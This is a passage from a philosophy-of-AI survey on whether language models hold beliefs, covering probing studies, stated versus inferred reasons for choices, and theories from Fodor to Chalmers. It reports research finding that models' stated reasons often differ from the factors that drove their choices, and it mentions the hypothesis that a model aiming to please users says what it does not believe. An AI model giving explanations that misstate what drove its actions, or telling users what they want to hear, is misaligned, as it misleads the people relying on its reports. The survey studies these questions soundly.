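where d_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f. In an invented example, A is one level better on efficacy and adherence but two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are equally durable. If the weights are 2.0 for efficacy, 0.3 for adherence and 0.8 for safety, and β₀ is zero, the sum is 2.0 + 0.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. The formula gives a 67% chance that the model chooses A, with efficacy as the main reason. If the model chooses A and names adherence, its stated reason differs from the one its other choices suggest.

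Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. On 100 new problems per theme, the formula's predicted choice matched the model's choice 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the formula's main reason only 61.0% of the time. The second rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software problems to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy problems. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it, so they were not naming attributes at random.

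The stated reason differed from the inferred one in 42.0% of cases when the two most important attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11.0% when one attribute clearly dominated. To check which reason had more influence, the researchers took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the attribute inferred by the formula changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%, so the stated reason often mattered too, though less than the inferred one.

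The split here is between how a model decides and how it explains its decision, so an observer should not rely on a model's own explanation to find out which of its beliefs it acted on. The split does not show that the model has two conflicting estimates of a fact, because the prompt contained all the relevant facts and the models differed only in how much weight they gave them. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak and local form of belief, since they used artificial choices between two options and did not connect the models' priorities to wider views about the world.

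### Unstable truth judgements inside the model and in its answers

None of these studies compared a model's answers with its activations. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) did so for sixteen open models from 2024, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. It examined how readily the boundary between true and untrue claims moves when claims about things that don't exist are treated as true. Some of these claims used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

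For the internal test, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the invented or fictional claims relabelled as true. For the behavioural test, they put 100 of those claims at the start of a prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. In both tests, they counted retractions, which are true statements that counted as true before the change but not after it. The table gives retractions as a share of all the true statements tested.

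| Subject | Probe, invented names | Probe, fiction | Prompt, invented names | Prompt, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medical treatments | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented names caused more retractions than fiction in every subject, both in the probe's results and in the models' answers. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity affects stability in both. However, the order of the subjects by stability was reversed, with word definitions the least stable for the probe and the most stable for the answers.

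Part of this reversal comes from how retractions were counted. Before seeing any added claims, the models had called about 61% of the true statements about cities true, but only about 40% of those about words, so they had more judgements to retract about cities. Among statements that initially counted as true, invented names caused retractions for the probe in 2% of those about cities, 6% about medicine and 47% about words. For the answers, the figures were 59%, 66% and 53%. Word definitions are still the least stable subject for the probe and the most stable for the answers, though the differences between subjects are now small for the answers.

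If the models' answers depended directly on the marker that the probe reads, one might expect the same subject to be the least stable in both tests, but the tests changed different things. The internal test retrained the probe and left the model and its activations unchanged, so it measures how close invented claims lie to true ones in activation space. The other test added 100 sentences to the prompt, which changes the activations. Some of the retractions may also have been a reaction to a long list of odd sentences, whatever their content, because the comparison prompt had no added text.

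The results also depended on the choice of probe. With a difference-in-means probe, fiction caused the most retractions and word definitions had the fewest. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's sensitivity to the distance between groups of statements, and they prefer their main probe. They may be right, but the agreement between the internal and behavioural results then depends on using the main probe.

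### Four combinations of internal and behavioural unity

Unity inside a model and unity in its behaviour can come apart in either direction, which gives four possibilities.

| Inside the model | In its behaviour | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common truth marker | Answers fit together | System A | Smolin and Wilder for the behaviour only |
| Common truth marker | Answers conflict | A model with one marker that plays several characters | Sturgeon and colleagues |
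| Separate mechanisms | Answers fit together | System B | Smolin and Wilder for the behaviour only |
| Separate mechanisms | Answers conflict | Separate procedures that contradict each other | No clear case |

Smolin and Wilder's study appears twice because their results fit both System A and System B. Someone with access to a capable model's activations could try to distinguish the two systems by training a probe to predict z on kidney cases and testing it on Werewolf. If the probe worked on Werewolf, the model would represent the two subjects in at least partly the same format. This experiment is feasible because the study used outputs from DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, whose weights are public.

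The combination with the most direct evidence is a common marker with conflicting answers. Light training made Llama 3.3 70B assert a character's false beliefs but barely changed a truth probe's scores for them. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of the character's era believed from falsehoods they would have rejected, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. The model may have one signal for truth and another for what the character would endorse, though the right angle is only weak evidence of that.

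Small models are the most likely to lack both a single internal representation of truth and a single belief that explains many answers. Bao and colleagues found that truth probes transferred less well to negated statements in weaker models, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted weaker models' answers less well. But the probes themselves may have caused the poor transfer, and the answers may have been noisy because the models had trouble following instructions. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, so they do not show that any one model lacks both.

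## What theories of belief say about a system with no single truth representation

Researchers might find a model that works like System B, with separate procedures for cities, sums and animals and no common marker of truth. This would not settle whether the model has beliefs, because philosophers disagree about what believing involves. Some hold that it requires a particular kind of internal state, while others think it depends on what a system does or would do.

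### Representationalism and the belief box

On the representationalist view, as Jerry Fodor stated it in 1987, a creature believes that p if it stands in a certain relation R to an internal symbol that means p. R is a functional relation, which means that the symbol is a belief rather than a hope because of how the creature uses it. Different beliefs involve different symbols but the same R.

R is nicknamed the "belief box," but the formula doesn't require a single place or a single kind of item. A company might record its debts in three ledgers and three currencies, and all the entries would be debts because the company has to pay them all. Similarly, System B's table match for "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and its digit result for "17 + 25 = 42" could both stand in R if System B used them as people use beliefs.

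Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take Fodor to require that representations influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will normally conclude q, whatever p and q are about. Suppose System B is given the premise "If Tripoli is in Libya, the fare is 17 + 25 dinars". Its table confirms that Tripoli is in Libya, and its digit rule can add the numbers. But System B won't conclude that the fare is 42 dinars unless something passes on the table's result. Fodor's view allows representations in several formats, as long as they can interact.

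Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold a stricter version, arguing in 2018 that beliefs are stored representations structured like sentences. In later work with Nicolas Porot, they listed features of such a system, including separable parts, logical operators such as "not", and availability for many kinds of inference. A common truth marker is not on the list. System B's table entry may qualify, since it pairs "Tripoli" with "Libya". Sums are harder to classify, because System B stores no claim about 17 + 25 and works out the total only when it needs it. But people also believe things they haven't stored. In Daniel Dennett's example, we believe zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although hardly anyone has stored that thought. Representationalists usually say we hold such beliefs implicitly, because we could quickly derive them from what we have stored.

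A critic could answer that this leaves out what makes a state a belief, since a model can represent "The earth is flat" without accepting it. In a footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein consider requiring a model to tag sentences systematically as true or false and to use the tag in working out what to write, but they admit that they don't have a full answer. System B partly meets this requirement. It treats matches and mismatches differently, and its advice to travellers depends on which it finds, so it has something like a separate tag for each subject. Representationalists have a reason to demand a common tag only where beliefs about different subjects need to work together.

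### Mácha's claim that models lack propositions

Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that current models have nothing suitable for tags of any kind to attach to. Only sentences or propositions can be true or false, he says, but models represent meaning at the level of tokens, so truth and falsity cannot constrain what they write. He calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that nobody supplies models with claims reliably marked as true. A model could have either problem without the other, since one trained only on truths might still fail to represent them as truths, and the ability to represent truths would be of little use to a model whose training text contained none.

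Mácha blames the truth representation problem for confabulation, in which a model confidently asserts something that appears nowhere in its training data. He compares a confabulating model to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. But on Mácha's account, a model can't choose to speak truthfully, as a bullshitter could, because it has no concept of truth.

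This argument rests partly on the fact that training rewards plausible text. But inferring from a model's training objective that it only predicts tokens is what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". The probing evidence also counts against Mácha. Probes at the end of a statement can often classify the whole statement as true or false, even when it contains "not", and no single token carries that information. Mácha could reply that a signal about a sentence falls short of a proposition, which should have parts that the model can recombine. But confabulation doesn't show that the signal is missing or has no effect. Yang and Jia's models gave wrong answers while carrying a signal that controlled whether they took those answers back.

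The objection does not apply to System B, because it compares a whole claim with an entry in its table. The objection better fits a model that relies on association alone and has no internal marker of truth.

### Functionalism and shared roles

Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects. Perception and testimony produce beliefs, beliefs combine to produce further beliefs, and beliefs together with desires produce action. The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a recipe for definition. Collect all such commonplaces in one long sentence, T, and replace the words "belief" and "desire" with variables:

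∃x ∃y T(x, y)

The result is the claim that some x and y are related to each other, to perception and to action as the commonplaces describe. Belief is whatever fills the place of x.

In System B, no single kind of state plays that role. A functionalist could instead accept any state on a list: a table match, an agreement of digits, or a high closeness score. Jaegwon Kim's work suggests an objection to such lists. "Jade" names two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a test on samples of jadeite doesn't support a general law about jade. Similarly, someone who learned how System B's table goes wrong would learn nothing from that about how its arithmetic goes wrong.

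The reply is that functional kinds group things by what they do. Coins, banknotes and bank balances are physically very different, but all are money, partly because people can exchange each for the others. A bus ticket has value too, but only on a bus. Similarly, several mechanisms can fill one role together if their results are interchangeable in this way. Suppose a traveller with 60 dinars asks whether she can afford two journeys within Libya that cost 17 and 25. The system has to work out which cities are in Libya, add the right fares, compare 42 with 60 and advise her. If System B can do this, its table and its digit rule are acting as parts of one system of belief. If it can only answer the geography and arithmetic questions separately, each procedure fills a smaller role within its own subject.

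Belief should also respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a creature ought to give up a belief when faced with strong counter-evidence, and so must be able to. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, which seems to rule out belief. They reply that its activations do change, as when a few examples in a prompt alter its later answers. A model could then have beliefs that are active during a conversation even if its stored information didn't count as belief. System B might meet this requirement only in part. It could include a newly described species when it compares animals, but its table of cities might be impossible to correct.

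### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists think belief is like fragility. To call something fragile is to say what would happen if someone dropped it. Fine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, though they break for different reasons. In Eric Schwitzgebel's 2002 version, to believe a claim is to match a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions we associate with believing it. These include dispositions to act or speak, to draw conclusions, and to have certain experiences, such as surprise on finding out that the claim is false. A believer need not have all of them, and the account places no condition on the mechanism behind them.

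System B answers that Tripoli is in Libya when asked, and sends travellers there when they want to visit Libya, so it fits the stereotype for speech and action well. Its tendency to draw conclusions depends on whether its procedures can work together, and nothing in its description suggests that it can feel surprise. On Schwitzgebel's account, it partly believes that Tripoli is in Libya. On a narrower dispositionalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Ruth Barcan Marcus, a system needs only to be disposed to behave as if a claim were true, and System B easily meets that condition.

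Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object to dispositionalism on the grounds that a theory of belief should explain dispositions. Calling a glass fragile doesn't explain why it broke, and a physicist would look for cracks. Dispositionalists can reply that predicting behavior and explaining it are separate tasks. An observer who knows that System B believes Tripoli is in Libya can predict what it will do in many situations she hasn't seen, and she can learn why by studying its table. This division works well for System B until something goes wrong. She couldn't learn from the dispositional description that an error in the table would affect every answer about Tripoli and none about sums.

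### Interpretationism and language models

Interpretationists start from how someone would make sense of a system. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in the work of Dennett and Donald Davidson a "bold conjecture" that there can be no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and what she does believe. He illustrates this with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what a subject believes and desires. Interpretationists differ on how interpretation works. Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Dennett credits a system with the beliefs that best predict its behaviour. Lewis imagined someone who knew all the physical facts about a person and had to work out which beliefs, desires and meanings best fitted them.

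This view defines belief partly in terms of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing p means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where p and one's other beliefs were true. An observer therefore cannot tell what a system believes from a single action. A system that sends a traveller to Tripoli when she wants to reach Libya may believe that the city is in Libya and want to help her, or believe that the city is in Syria and want to mislead her.

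Interpretationists attribute beliefs based on a system's whole pattern of behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this view requires no particular internal correlates of belief. They turned to it because of a puzzle about names. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for one of its parts. The name can't have inherited its reference from the training text, but an intention to name that part would explain how it refers.

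Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend an account of language models that they call "objective interpretationism". In a comment to the Substack writer pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. He says plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them, which it does if they help explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, whether or not the system has structured internal representations. In reply, pauldfr at first doubted the comparison, because geologists treat plates as real units that cause earthquakes. Someone who explains behaviour without any claim about internal states may not be entitled to treat beliefs as causes in the same way.

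System B shows that the disagreement matters less than it seems. Within a single subject, saying that System B believes Tripoli is in Libya explains its answers, and the table match is a good candidate for their cause. If a system accepts two claims from different subjects, an interpreter would expect it to accept them joined by "and". If System B often fails to do this, its beliefs explain its behaviour less well, and the best theory will have to list exceptions. Interpretationism does not require internal unity, but a lack of it may affect behaviour that the interpreter has to explain.

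Goldstein also thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs belonging to a whole model. He and Lederman treat each conversation as roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, Llama asserted a historical character's errors while a truth probe's readings barely changed. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the probe may have measured something that belongs to the model rather than the character. However, the lightly trained characters often retracted those errors when challenged, so crediting them with the beliefs would explain only some of their behaviour.

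### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a hypothetical machine as a test case for any theory based on behaviour alone. Its makers store every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It converses as well as a person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own.

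Millière and Buckner explain why language models are not literally lookup tables. The models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that their training data did not contain. A full table would also be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens. Even if only ten tokens were sensible at each step, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

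Block's machine is a serious problem for someone who thinks that believing p is only behaving as if p. Schwitzgebel can answer it because his stereotype includes dispositions to draw conclusions and to have experiences. The machine moves from one stored line to the next without drawing any conclusion, and there is no reason to think it has experiences. An interpretationist might say that the machine is physically impossible, so a giant table will never be the best explanation of any real conversation partner. This defence is weaker for the conjecture that Byrne describes, because its supporters hold it to be true a priori, so it should also cover machines that nobody could build.

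An interpretationist could give a better defence by adding the modest condition that related answers have a common source inside the system. System B also has a table, but it lists facts about cities. If an engineer changes the entry for Tripoli, System B's true-or-false answers, directions and travel advice will all change together, whereas changing one line in Block's machine will affect only the conversations that reach that line. The condition excludes Block's machine without requiring the same truth marker for every subject.

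### Deriving beliefs from preferences

Decision theorists have a precise method for working out what an agent believes from what it chooses. Leonard Savage gave the classic proof in 1954. A simple procedure shows the idea:

1. Offer the agent a prize if Tripoli is in Libya, or the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls has a number no higher than k.
2. Raise k until the agent has no preference between the two offers. If that happens at k = 90, its probability for the claim about Tripoli is 0.9.
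3. Give the best available outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent has no preference between some other outcome and a 70% chance of the best one (with the worst otherwise), that outcome has a utility of 0.7.

Savage's representation theorem gives conditions under which this kind of method must succeed. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Its choice between two options must not depend on circumstances in which both lead to the same result. If these and some more technical conditions hold, there is a probability function P and a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. P is unique, and U is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

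The theorem contains no premise about the agent's internal workings, so System B could meet its conditions. But one of those conditions requires some unity, because System B must be able to compare bets on different subjects. To compare a bet on Tripoli with a bet on hyenas, it has to put a match strength from its table and a closeness score from its animal procedure on a common scale, which it could do just before choosing. The theorem does not require a common marker any earlier, but a system that could not make such comparisons would have no single P.

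The uniqueness of P also depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility. An agent that gives the claim about Tripoli a probability of 0.9, and values the prize at 1 either way, has a product of 0.9 for winning if the claim is true and 0.1 for winning if it is false. An agent that gives the claim a probability of 0.5, and values the prize at 1.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, has the same products, so it makes the same choices.

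Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that deriving beliefs from preferences would suit language models, which cannot collect on a bet and, in 2024, did little long-term planning. If a model has no real preferences, its beliefs cannot be derived from them. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that three other common methods of measuring a model's degree of belief are unreliable. A model's stated confidence varies because the model generates text partly at random. The agreement among repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls. And the probability that a model gives to a string of words is not obviously its confidence in the claim they express.

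Models that work as agents weaken the doubt about preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into smaller ones, write and test programs, and change course when a plan fails. Such an agent faces trade-offs, such as whether to test a repair. Suppose a one-minute test would find any fault, and a fault found later would add 20 minutes of work. Testing saves time on average only if the chance of a fault is above 1/20, or 5%. If the test takes five minutes, the threshold is 25%. An agent that runs the short test but skips the long one behaves as if the chance of a fault were between 5% and 25%.

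Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons for caution. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training seems to produce a patchwork of tendencies that shift with the prompt. The first partly helps in measuring belief, because if the instructions say what counts as success, the observer already knows much of U and has only P left to find. The patchwork is a bigger problem. An agent trained always to run tests would run them whatever it believed, and if an agent's choices changed with the wording of the task, no single P could represent its preferences. So Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt no longer rules out the method, but researchers would have to vary the costs and the wording before trusting its results.

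### The 1990 argument against beliefs in networks

Philosophers debated a similar problem before language models existed. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs. They claimed that everyday talk of belief assumes "propositional modularity", meaning that each belief is a distinct state with its own content and can cause behaviour while other beliefs play no part. Suppose Alice believes that she could read her e-mail at her office, and also that she could see her research assistant there. We assume that she might go because of only one of these beliefs, even though either would have been enough.

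Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, which gave a value near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The network's 68 connections stored all sixteen answers together, so they thought it made no sense to ask which part held the information that dogs have fur, or whether that information had caused a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, and its connection strengths were quite different. Both networks classified "Dogs have fur" as true, but nothing in a description of their connections corresponded to a shared belief.

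Andy Clark replied that they had looked at too low a level. He pointed to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Versions trained from different random connections ended up with different connections, but their middle units grouped the inputs in nearly the same way. If these groupings predict what a network will do, they are a reasonable place to look for distinct states. Paul Smolensky looked for a shared property in the geometry of the connections. Stich, in a response with Ted Warfield, found neither proposal convincing.

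Another reply, in the spirit of Dennett, is that everyday talk of belief doesn't assume anything so definite about the inside of the head. Lewis said that we have beliefs the way we have the blues or the shivers, so the plural need not refer to separate, countable items. Tsvetkov presents Dennett's approach as an alternative to the 1990 argument and observes that new tools for examining networks have revived the question.

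Clark's groupings were an early version of what researchers now look for in activations with probes and sparse autoencoders. These tools also make the argument's empirical premise less secure for current models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it answered multi-step questions by combining separately stored facts.

The precedent is less close to System B than it first appears. The 1990 network had a single output unit that marked every statement as true or false, but its contents were hard to separate, whereas System B has an easily separated entry for Tripoli and no common marker. The argument would count against System B only if everyday talk assumed a common code for everything a person believes, which is much less plausible than propositional modularity. When we ask whether Alice went to the office for her e-mail or her assistant,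 we need to know which belief moved her, not whether the two beliefs have the same format.

### What ChatGPT's behaviour leaves unsettled

Goldstein and Levinstein apply several of these theories to real chatbots. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect output and support something like ordinary reasoning. The structure of these states can also mirror what they represent. For instance, given the numerical codes for a few shades of red, GPT-3 could apply the same pattern to shades of blue. Finally, training selects these states for usefulness, much as evolution selects traits.

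Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have dispositions to act that are stable enough. In one study, GPT-3 and GPT-4 played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 tended to propose more generous splits if it had earlier played the responder, but GPT-4 did not change its offer. Goldstein and Levinstein find such behaviour suggestive but not decisive. They think instability across prompts is perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models. One response is to treat each session as a separate agent. Another is to suppose that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe.

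They think that representationalists will have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model while its behaviour provides limited evidence. Friedman and Duede disagree and want research to start from behaviour. They cite a similar argument about the study of the brain. They also argue that a probe can only look for the concept its designer chose. For example, researchers studying Othello-GPT got very different results when they labelled squares relative to the player whose turn it was instead of as black or white.

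For System B, neither behavioural evidence nor a probe would be enough alone, because its answers might not reveal that it lacks a flag, and a probe could not show how the system uses its table signal. Dispositionalists and interpretationists hold that behaviour is part of what makes a state a belief, while representationalists treat it as evidence of what role an internal state plays.

None of the theories requires a common truth marker for belief. Their verdicts on System B depend much more on what it can do when a task involves several subjects, which its description doesn't specify.

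| Theory | Verdict on System B | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism, Fodor's version | Has beliefs within each subject | Beliefs across subjects if results pass between procedures; weaker still if they also fail to support inference within a subject |
| Representationalism, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version | Table entries may be beliefs, sums are implicit beliefs at best, and animal judgements are doubtful | Evidence that the animal procedure draws on stored claims with separable parts |
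| Functionalism | Has beliefs if its procedures jointly guide inference and action | Inability to combine results, or to revise them in the light of evidence |
| Dispositionalism, Schwitzgebel's version | Partly believes | More of the expected inferences, or evidence of experiences such as surprise |
| Interpretationism | Has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour | Frequent failures on tasks that mix subjects |
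| Decision theory | Has degrees of belief if its choices meet the theorem's conditions | Choices that shift with wording, or bets on different subjects that it cannot compare |

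## Attributing belief by subject, by context and by degree

An observer can still say what a piecemeal truth tracker believes, as long as she specifies where the attribution holds. "System B believes that Tripoli is in Libya" may suggest that the belief is available in everything System B does. "When it handles questions about cities, System B believes that Tripoli is in Libya" is a weaker claim, but it still supports many predictions. Philosophers have developed restricted attributions of this kind for people, whose beliefs don't always fit together either.

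### Belief within a subject

Limiting an attribution of belief to one subject suits System B well because it uses different procedures for different subjects. The attribution is fair only if the table match guides more than true-or-false answers and the observer's method of reading the match works on new cities.

She also has to find out where the subject ends. "More people live in Tripoli than in Benghazi" is about cities but also compares two numbers, so either the table or the digit rule might handle it. If she changes the table's entry for Tripoli and the answer changes, the table is involved. Until she runs a test like this, "about cities" is her own label, which may not match any division inside the system.

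### Fragmentation

A single subject can hold conflicting beliefs. David Lewis described an example of his own in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway were at least 50 degrees apart, so the third was false.

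Lewis denied that he had ever believed all three claims together. He said his beliefs were in fragments, and he used different fragments in different situations. One contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the claim that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. He might have relied on one when walking to a shop and on the other when catching a train. Once he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

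Lewis's account, applied to a language model, ties a belief to whatever in the prompt brings it into action. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version also ties beliefs to kinds of action, so a model might have one belief when it writes an essay and another when it chooses a command to run. Stalnaker used fragmentation to explain why deduction takes effort. Someone may hold two premises in separate fragments and draw no conclusion until she brings them together. A model can bring them together by writing out both premises as it reasons.

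Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo make the restriction more precise. They argue that to predict someone's behaviour, we need to know what information is available to her for which purposes, as well as what she knows. A person may be unable to name an English word ending in "mt" yet confirm at once that "dreamt" is one. One could describe her with a table that pairs each circumstance with the information available to her in it. In a similar table for some of the models in Yang and Jia's retraction study, "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" would be paired with her correct birthplace, but "Name a politician born in New York City" would not.

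Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation could be useful even to a thinker with unlimited memory and attention. If people automatically accept some of what they see or hear, they will take in falsehoods, and a falsehood confined to one fragment does less damage than one that guides everything they do. A model that reads web pages could benefit in the same way. It might use a seller's claims to summarise the seller's page but ignore them when deciding what to buy. The observer would then tie the belief to the source the model is working from.

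None of these accounts specifies an internal format. System A would be fragmented if the situation affected how it set its flag, and System B would not be fragmented if the results of each procedure were available for every task.

### Belief relative to a question

Seth Yalcin's 2018 account ties belief to a question. A question divides the possibilities into answers that exclude one another, and a believer rules out some of them. In simplified form, if Q is the set of possible answers and B(Q) is the set the believer leaves open, then

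she believes p relative to Q if p is true on every answer in B(Q)

B(Q) may be undefined for some questions, because the believer has no view on them. This helps with an example of Stalnaker's. In 1700, William III believed that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but it would be odd to say he believed this, since he had no way of asking whether a war would be nuclear.

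Attributing belief by question is more precise than attributing it by subject. A model could have a settled answer to "Does this drug suit most adults?" but none to "Does this drug have any dangerous side effects?", though both are about the same drug. Questions also differ from prompts, because two prompts can ask the same question in different words. If a model's answer depends only on the question, rewording the prompt should not change it. If rewording does change the answer, the observer has to attribute the belief by prompt instead, which lets her predict less.

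### Too many fragments

With enough fragments, an observer could explain any behaviour. Suppose she tests one claim with ten yes-or-no prompts, five conversational and five checking. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and a separate belief for each prompt would fit them all. One belief for the conversational prompts and another for the checking prompts would fit only four patterns. If the answers match one of those four, the division has explained something, and it predicts the answer to an eleventh prompt of either kind.

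The observer therefore has to decide how to divide the contexts before she sees the answers. The same rule keeps a decoding scheme from becoming a list with a separate entry for each subject. Real models are noisy, so she might accept a division that correctly predicts nine answers out of ten, but she shouldn't invent a new fragment to explain the tenth.

### In-between believing

Some cases don't divide neatly by subject or context. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2001 that a person can be in between believing something and not believing it. In his later example, Juliet is a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she expects less from Black students before they have spoken, and is surprised when one makes an insightful remark. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional view, she has some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality and lacks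 others. A simple yes or no to whether she believes it would leave something out, and a full answer would list which dispositions she has.

In-between belief is different from being unsure. Someone who is 60% confident that a shop is open will say it's probably open, accept a bet at good enough odds, and perhaps phone ahead, all of which fit one degree of confidence. An in-between believer may assert a claim without hesitation and then plan as if it were false. A model that shows seven of the ten dispositions that go with believing a claim isn't necessarily 70% confident in it.

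An observer should call a model an in-between believer only after testing several kinds of disposition and finding that the results stay mixed, since a single stray answer could be a mistake. The label reflects the mixed evidence, but predicts very little by itself. "In between, because it asserts the claim but never acts on it" is more useful because it helps predict what the model will do the next time it has to act.

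### Davidson's objection to isolated beliefs

Dividing belief too finely creates another difficulty, because on Donald Davidson's view, often called holism, a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs. In 1982 he discussed a dog that barks up an oak because a cat seems to have climbed it. Davidson argued that to believe the cat went up the tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need soil and water. He gave no fixed list, but he held that if the dog had no beliefs of this kind, nothing would make its state a belief about a tree.

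System B's table pairs "Tripoli" with "Libya". If System B did nothing else with the entry, the table might as well record which labels go on which boxes. We have more reason to call the entry a belief about a city if System B also infers that someone in Tripoli is in Libya, rejects "Tripoli is a river", and uses the entry to plan a journey. These links extend from geography to travel and other subjects that involve cities. They don't have to extend to arithmetic, since a person who can't add still has beliefs about where cities are.

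A reasonable answer to Davidson would require two kinds of integration. A state should connect with enough other states to give its concepts their meaning, and the system should be able to combine it with beliefs from another subject when a task needs both. The belief that a drug is safe would need links to beliefs about doses, illness, harm and advice, but not to beliefs about capital cities. Neither this answer nor Davidson gives an exact minimum.

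His holism rules out a belief standing alone, but it is also compatible with large fragments that conflict. In another paper from 1982, he explained irrational action by supposing that a mind can have parts, each with beliefs and desires that mostly support one another.

Davidson also thought that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so must understand that a belief can be mistaken. This requirement is harder for System B to meet because it seems to call for a general idea of truth, which System B lacks. But having that idea doesn't require a common marker on every belief. A system that could recognise its own mistakes in any subject might have the idea even if it detected each kind of mistake differently. Many philosophers also reject the requirement because it would deny beliefs to babies and most animals.

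### The model, the conversation or the persona

Attributing a belief also requires identifying who or what holds it. A company may run one trained model in thousands of conversations at once, and some users will persuade it to speak as someone else. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He credits this entity with quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as believing it, and the term leaves open whether this is real belief. The standard is low enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, Chalmers's own example, which Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. The vacuum cleaner's map lets us interpret it as believing that a flat occupies a certain space. By this standard, System B easily has quasi-beliefs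 about cities.

Chalmers considers several candidates for the believer. The trained model fits poorly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. A piece of hardware also fits poorly, because one conversation can move between servers and one server can handle many conversations. A virtual instance, which is the model running on a single conversation, avoids these problems. But a chat service may switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a thread, a series of instances that each receive the conversation so far from the one before.

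Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think a change of model breaks the continuity. A new model can't use the information the old one stored as it read and wrote, so it has to build its own from the transcript. They give the example of a study in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began writing a line to rhyme with "grab it". If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive only the text and might choose a different rhyme. By the same reasoning, it might not recover a conclusion that the first model had reached but not written down.

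Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for the believer, both based on personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that a model can return to, such as those of the helpful assistant. On the instance-persona view, the believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a change of persona means a new believer. On the model-persona view, the believer is the machinery in a model that produces a persona wherever it appears.

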